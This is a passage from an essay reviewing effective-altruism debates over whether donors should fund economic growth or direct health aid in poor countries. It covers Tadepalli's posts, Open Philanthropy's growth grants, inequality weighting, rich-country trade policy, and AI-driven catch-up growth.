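After 25 years, average income in poor countries would therefore be about a fifth of what it would have been with immediate adoption. On the note's assumptions, it would still rise from $4,200 to roughly $22,000 with the delay, compared with about $108,000 without it.

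The factor of five depends heavily on full automation and 18% growth. Latham-Proença takes the growth figure from a simulation by Korinek and Suh in which people invest 56% of output. If AI automates only half of the remaining work, growth peaks at 7.7% and the same delay leads to a factor of about 1.8. He also assumes robots that can do most physical work. Without them, he concedes, his main point becomes much less important, because poor countries could specialise in the physical jobs that machines can't do. Tadepalli's doubts about manufacturing also apply here, because Coefficient Giving assumes that growth accelerates in rich countries without testing it.

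The delay could also be longer than ten years. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, objected that many poor countries never finished adopting earlier technologies. The few that caught up began by exporting goods made with cheap labour, and AI might automate that work first. Latham-Proença agrees that it is probably too optimistic to assume that every country will eventually get the full boost.

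Even so, late adoption in poor countries could not by itself prevent explosive growth in world output. The 5.4 billion people in the model produce about $23 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of the world's $110 trillion. If their economies kept growing at 2.5% a year, the rest of the world would have to grow by about 37% for world output to grow by 30%. That required rate would fall slightly each year as the poor countries' share of output shrank.

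## Whether donors should pay for growth or for direct help

A donor who wants to help people in poor countries can try to remove the obstacles that keep those countries poor, or can pay for things that help people now, such as bed nets against malaria. EA donors have mostly paid for direct help, often through the health charities that GiveWell recommends. Tadepalli, who works at GiveWell but doesn't speak for it, has written about this choice since 2022.

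### The argument for growth

Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead made the best-known case for growth in a 2020 EA Forum essay. They criticised "randomista development", the practice of recommending only programmes that can be tested in randomised controlled trials, which compare people chosen by lot to get help with people who don't get it. In 2018 GiveWell moved $161 million to charities with this kind of evidence.

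Hillebrandt and Halstead start from the close link between welfare and income. The economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow built a measure of welfare that counts consumption, leisure, inequality and length of life, and its correlation with GDP per head is 0.96. Sixty years of better public health added about eight years to life expectancy at any given income. But a country whose income per head rose from $1,000 to $32,500 in that time, which takes growth of about 6% a year, would typically gain more than twenty years.

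They then argue that direct help, such as deworming pills, doesn't explain why Danes are better off than Ugandans. In a survey of 4,000 people in three Indian states about how they had escaped poverty, only three named help from an NGO. Hillebrandt and Halstead admit that people may not notice such help, or may prefer to credit their own work.

All this shows that growth matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that donors can increase it. In a hypothetical country of 50 million people who each earn $2,000 a year, raising incomes by 1% for ten years would be worth $10 billion. A $1 million grant with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing this would have an expected value of $10 million, ten times its cost. If the chance were one in 100,000, the expected value would be only a tenth of the cost, and nobody knows how to tell which of those chances a grant has.

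Hillebrandt and Halstead's own model gives a similarly wide range. On some plausible assumptions, paying for growth does thousands of times as much good as giving people cash. On weaker assumptions, it does about as much good as the best trial-tested programmes. Hillebrandt and Halstead guessed that about four person-years of research would be enough to find growth projects substantially better than GiveWell's top charities.

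### Specific problems

Tadepalli opened his series on poor countries with this argument, which he called compelling. He argued that it had produced no results because EAs understand growth too abstractly to act on it. A donor can evaluate a plan to make farm machinery cheaper in a particular country, but not a proposal to "lobby for general economic liberalization". He wanted readers to go through the research like entrepreneurs, looking for a bottleneck they might know how to remove.

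Donors can also use this research to rule out projects. If people who leave farming gain little because they lack skills, paying them to move won't achieve much, and education or job training looks more promising.

Tadepalli deliberately left out some causes of growth. He accepts that a large body of work finds good institutions important for development, but he skipped it because he didn't believe it would yield promising interventions. He left out government policies that distort farm sizes for much the same reason. This makes sense for someone choosing projects, but if bad government is what holds a country back, cheaper tractors may not help much, and donors won't learn that from a list of fundable problems.

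### Why EA came to favour health

In the March 2026 forum post *Why do EAs focus on global health over global development?*, Brobin (2026) asked why EAs give so much more to health than to development, when development would let countries prevent health-related deaths themselves. In the replies, Tadepalli separated the reasons that might justify the preference from the history behind it.

Tadepalli gave two possible justifications for favouring health programmes over development programmes. Health programmes such as malaria nets have much stronger evidence than almost any development programme, with more studies and trials. They are also cheap, because they deliver goods such as nets and pills. The development programmes that work tend to cost more per person because staff have to adapt them to each family. His example was graduation programmes, which typically give very poor households an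 asset such as livestock, along with training and regular visits.

The focus on direct help came about more by accident. GiveWell was looking for the cheapest and best-proven programmes, and others followed it. Early EA philosophers such as Toby Ord used health examples to show how much more good one charity can do than another. Health researchers were also already used to calculating cost-effectiveness, and development researchers have only partly caught up. Another commenter added that Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, said in 2013 that GiveWell had chosen "proven" programmes because they were easier to evaluate, and that he thought more speculative ones were better.

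So GiveWell's early choice depended partly on what it could check. That is a good reason for a new organisation to start with health, but it is weak evidence that health does more good than growth.

### What a trial can show

A trial can show what a programme caused. If researchers hand out bed nets in a hundred villages chosen at random, those villages should on average resemble the ones without nets in every other way, so a large difference in deaths must come from the nets. Nets are also much the same everywhere, which makes it easier to apply the result elsewhere.

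Growth research rarely has such a comparison. Suppose a reform adds one percentage point to a country's growth, while growth also varies by about three points from year to year for unrelated reasons. An economist who compares average growth over T years before the reform and T years after it faces a typical error of

3 × √(2/T) percentage points

The economist needs data from 72 years before the reform and 72 years after it to reduce the error to half a point, which is small enough to see the effect with reasonable confidence. A trial comparing 72 countries that got the reform with 72 that didn't would be equally precise after one year, but nobody can run it. Development economists look for natural experiments instead, but these can give conflicting results, as the studies of the Green Revolution do.

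Randomised trials compare people within one economy, so they can miss changes that affect everyone in it, including most of what people mean by growth. They can still test parts of the growth process, as the trial of free consulting for Indian textile firms did.

Open Philanthropy was at first sceptical of funding growth, but decided to do so after spending two years on research and interviewing more than fifty experts. *Economic Growth in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, Latham-Proença and Kim, 2024) announced a programme of at least $30 million over three years. One early grant of $500,000 let the economist Arvind Subramanian take leave from his university to advise the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which then adopted two of his team's proposals for its energy market.

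Tamil Nadu has 76 million people, so the grant cost less than one cent per person. It would pay for itself if it raised the average income by a cent, once. But no statistician could detect a gain of one cent, or even several dollars, among the other changes in incomes there. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and colleagues accept that they may never know whether their grants increased growth, and that some might reduce it. They plan to track milestones such as new laws, but warn that governments may never carry out the laws they pass.

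### Who gets the extra income

Even if a donor could reliably buy growth, its value would depend on who received the extra income. In August 2022 Tadepalli tried to estimate how much this matters, in a post he has since retitled *Inequality is a (small) problem for EA and economic growth*.

He argues that inequality matters even to people who care only about total wellbeing, because an extra dollar does more for a poor person. In his example, Alice earns $80, Bob earns $20, and the wellbeing of each is the logarithm of their income. If the economy grows by $10 and they split it evenly, total wellbeing rises by

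ln(85/80) + ln(25/20) ≈ 0.28

If Alice gets $8 and Bob gets $2, it rises by only 0.19.

Open Philanthropy's estimates measured the benefit of income on a logarithmic scale, so a 10% raise is worth as much to a millionaire as to someone in poverty. Tadepalli found this implausible. He preferred a formula in which an extra dollar is worth c^(−η) to a person with income c. The logarithmic scale sets η to 1, but studies of people's decisions put it at about 1.5. At 1.5, someone with ten times the income values an extra dollar about 32 times less, rather than ten times less.

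Tadepalli put this into a model Open Philanthropy built to value research spending. The model counts a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year as 1X, and cash for the extremely poor as 100X. After he removed the parts specific to research, faster productivity growth worldwide scored 169X. Raising η to 1.5 cut that to 16X, and he concluded that growth looked far worse than helping the extremely poor directly.

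Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy then found an error in the spreadsheet. Tadepalli had applied the new formula to the gains from growth but not to the cash transfers he was comparing them with. After the correction, growth scored 130X, a fall of about a quarter instead of 90%. Tadepalli told Berger he was "absolutely right", added "small" to the title and rewrote his conclusions.

His adjustment for unequal growth also survived. American incomes have grown unequally since 1976, and when he used each income group's actual gains instead of the average, the score fell from 169X to 108X, even with gains measured in logarithms. He applies this 36% discount to the whole world because China, India and Indonesia are only slightly more equal than the United States. He also says that American growth in this period was exceptionally unequal, so the discount may be too large for other places.

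Both 130X and 108X still exceed the 100X for cash transfers, but the margin doesn't mean much. The 100X assumes logarithmic utility, under which a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone with a hundredth of the income. With η at 1.5, it is worth 1,000 times as much. Berger warned that the choice of reference income could also matter a lot, and Tadepalli agreed.

The strongest objection in the comments was that lower benefits can't be used to judge cost-effectiveness without knowing what it costs to produce growth. Tadepalli conceded that he hadn't rigorously compared the two approaches. The commenter also wanted separate figures for poor countries, where growth might be worth much more than the worldwide average. In any case, a discount of a quarter or a third is tiny compared with Hillebrandt and Halstead's range, which runs from parity to a factor of thousands.

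### Changing policy in rich countries

In *Long-distance development policy*, published in January 2025, Tadepalli suggested that EAs also look for opportunities in rich countries. He built on the economist Nathan Nunn's argument that rich countries give aid to people while harming them through trade and migration rules.

The most striking example is the anti-dumping duty that Mississippi catfish farmers won against their Vietnamese competitors in 2003. Governments may impose such duties on goods that foreigners sell below their price at home. Among Vietnamese households that specialised in catfish, average real income per person fell by 40%. Nunn comments that no known aid programme raises incomes by as much, though the figure covers only one group of farmers. Tadepalli thinks Nunn comes too close to blaming the West for everything, and he adds ways rich countries could do good, such as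 returning money that corrupt officials have hidden abroad.

His other proposals are similarly narrow. He suggests faster visas for business travellers. Ethiopians, for example, need a visa in advance for nearly every country, and one study estimates that visa restrictions reduce welfare in the worst-affected countries by up to 5%. He would also make it cheaper for migrants to send money home. They send about $781 billion a year, nearly four times all foreign aid, and lose 6–7% of it, or about $50 billion, in fees. He also wants campaigners to use consumer pressure on companies.

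Many people told Tadepalli that lobbying rich governments was hopeless because of special interests. He replied that this is true of immigration or trade as a whole, but not of every detail within them. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, works on obscure visa rules that few people feel strongly about. He calls it a proof of concept, though he admits he doesn't know how effective it is.

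Commenters doubted that EA money would add much. Free trade is a 250-year-old idea with rich backers on both left and right. One commenter thought early 2025, when Donald Trump was promoting tariffs, was about the worst time to push it. The same person suspected that much of the cost of remittances comes from reaching villages without banks, which rich governments can't fix. Tadepalli had cited a 400% rise in Indonesia's minimum wage after campaigns against sweatshops, but another reader noted that the real rise was far smaller.

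Tadepalli didn't compare any of these ideas with GiveWell's top charities and said such a comparison wouldn't be interesting. He only wanted to show that this kind of advocacy could improve people's lives. A donor with a fixed budget would still need the comparison.

Open Philanthropy had listed some of the same targets three months earlier, including anti-dumping duties and stolen money. It hoped that work on stolen money would make corruption less profitable, giving powerful people more reason to support growth. That would improve institutions from outside, which Tadepalli had seen no prospect of doing when he began his series. By 2025 he too was arguing that returning stolen money would discourage corruption.

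### AI and his priorities

Neither the 2022 post nor the 2025 one discusses how AI might change the choice. The 2025 post mentions AI only to point out that EAs who work on AI policy know how to lobby governments. Tadepalli (2026) connects AI and development more directly in *Six takes on AI and global development*, published in November. He says that people wrongly expect him to have insight into the subject because he was a development economist before he moved into AI safety, and he calls his opinions "worth very little".

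Tadepalli thinks AI has ended poor countries' chance of getting rich by exporting services such as call centres and back-office legal work, a route he already considered overrated. If he wrote the earlier forum comment that AI would have no first-order impact on their service sectors, he has changed his mind. The economist Dani Rodrik instead favours services for the home market, such as transport and shops. Tadepalli agrees that AI threatens these less, but doubts that they can grow without manufacturing, because a transport industry needs goods to carry.

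He expects growth to come instead from machines with AI built into them, such as self-driving tractors and warehouse robots. He therefore sees making it easier for poor countries to acquire such machines as the priority, and he thinks the main barrier is the cost of importing them. This idea resembles the capital-embodied growth model he favoured in 2024, but he credits this version to Rafael Latham-Proença, who also estimated the cost of a ten-year delay.

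In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, Proenca (2026) takes transformative AI as given and doesn't predict when it will come. He argues that whoever owns the robots will get rich, so poor countries should try to own more of them. He thinks poor countries will probably no longer be able to grow through labour-intensive exports. If he is right, a donor would have less reason to campaign for lower tariffs on clothing and more reason to help a firm in Malawi finance its first robot.
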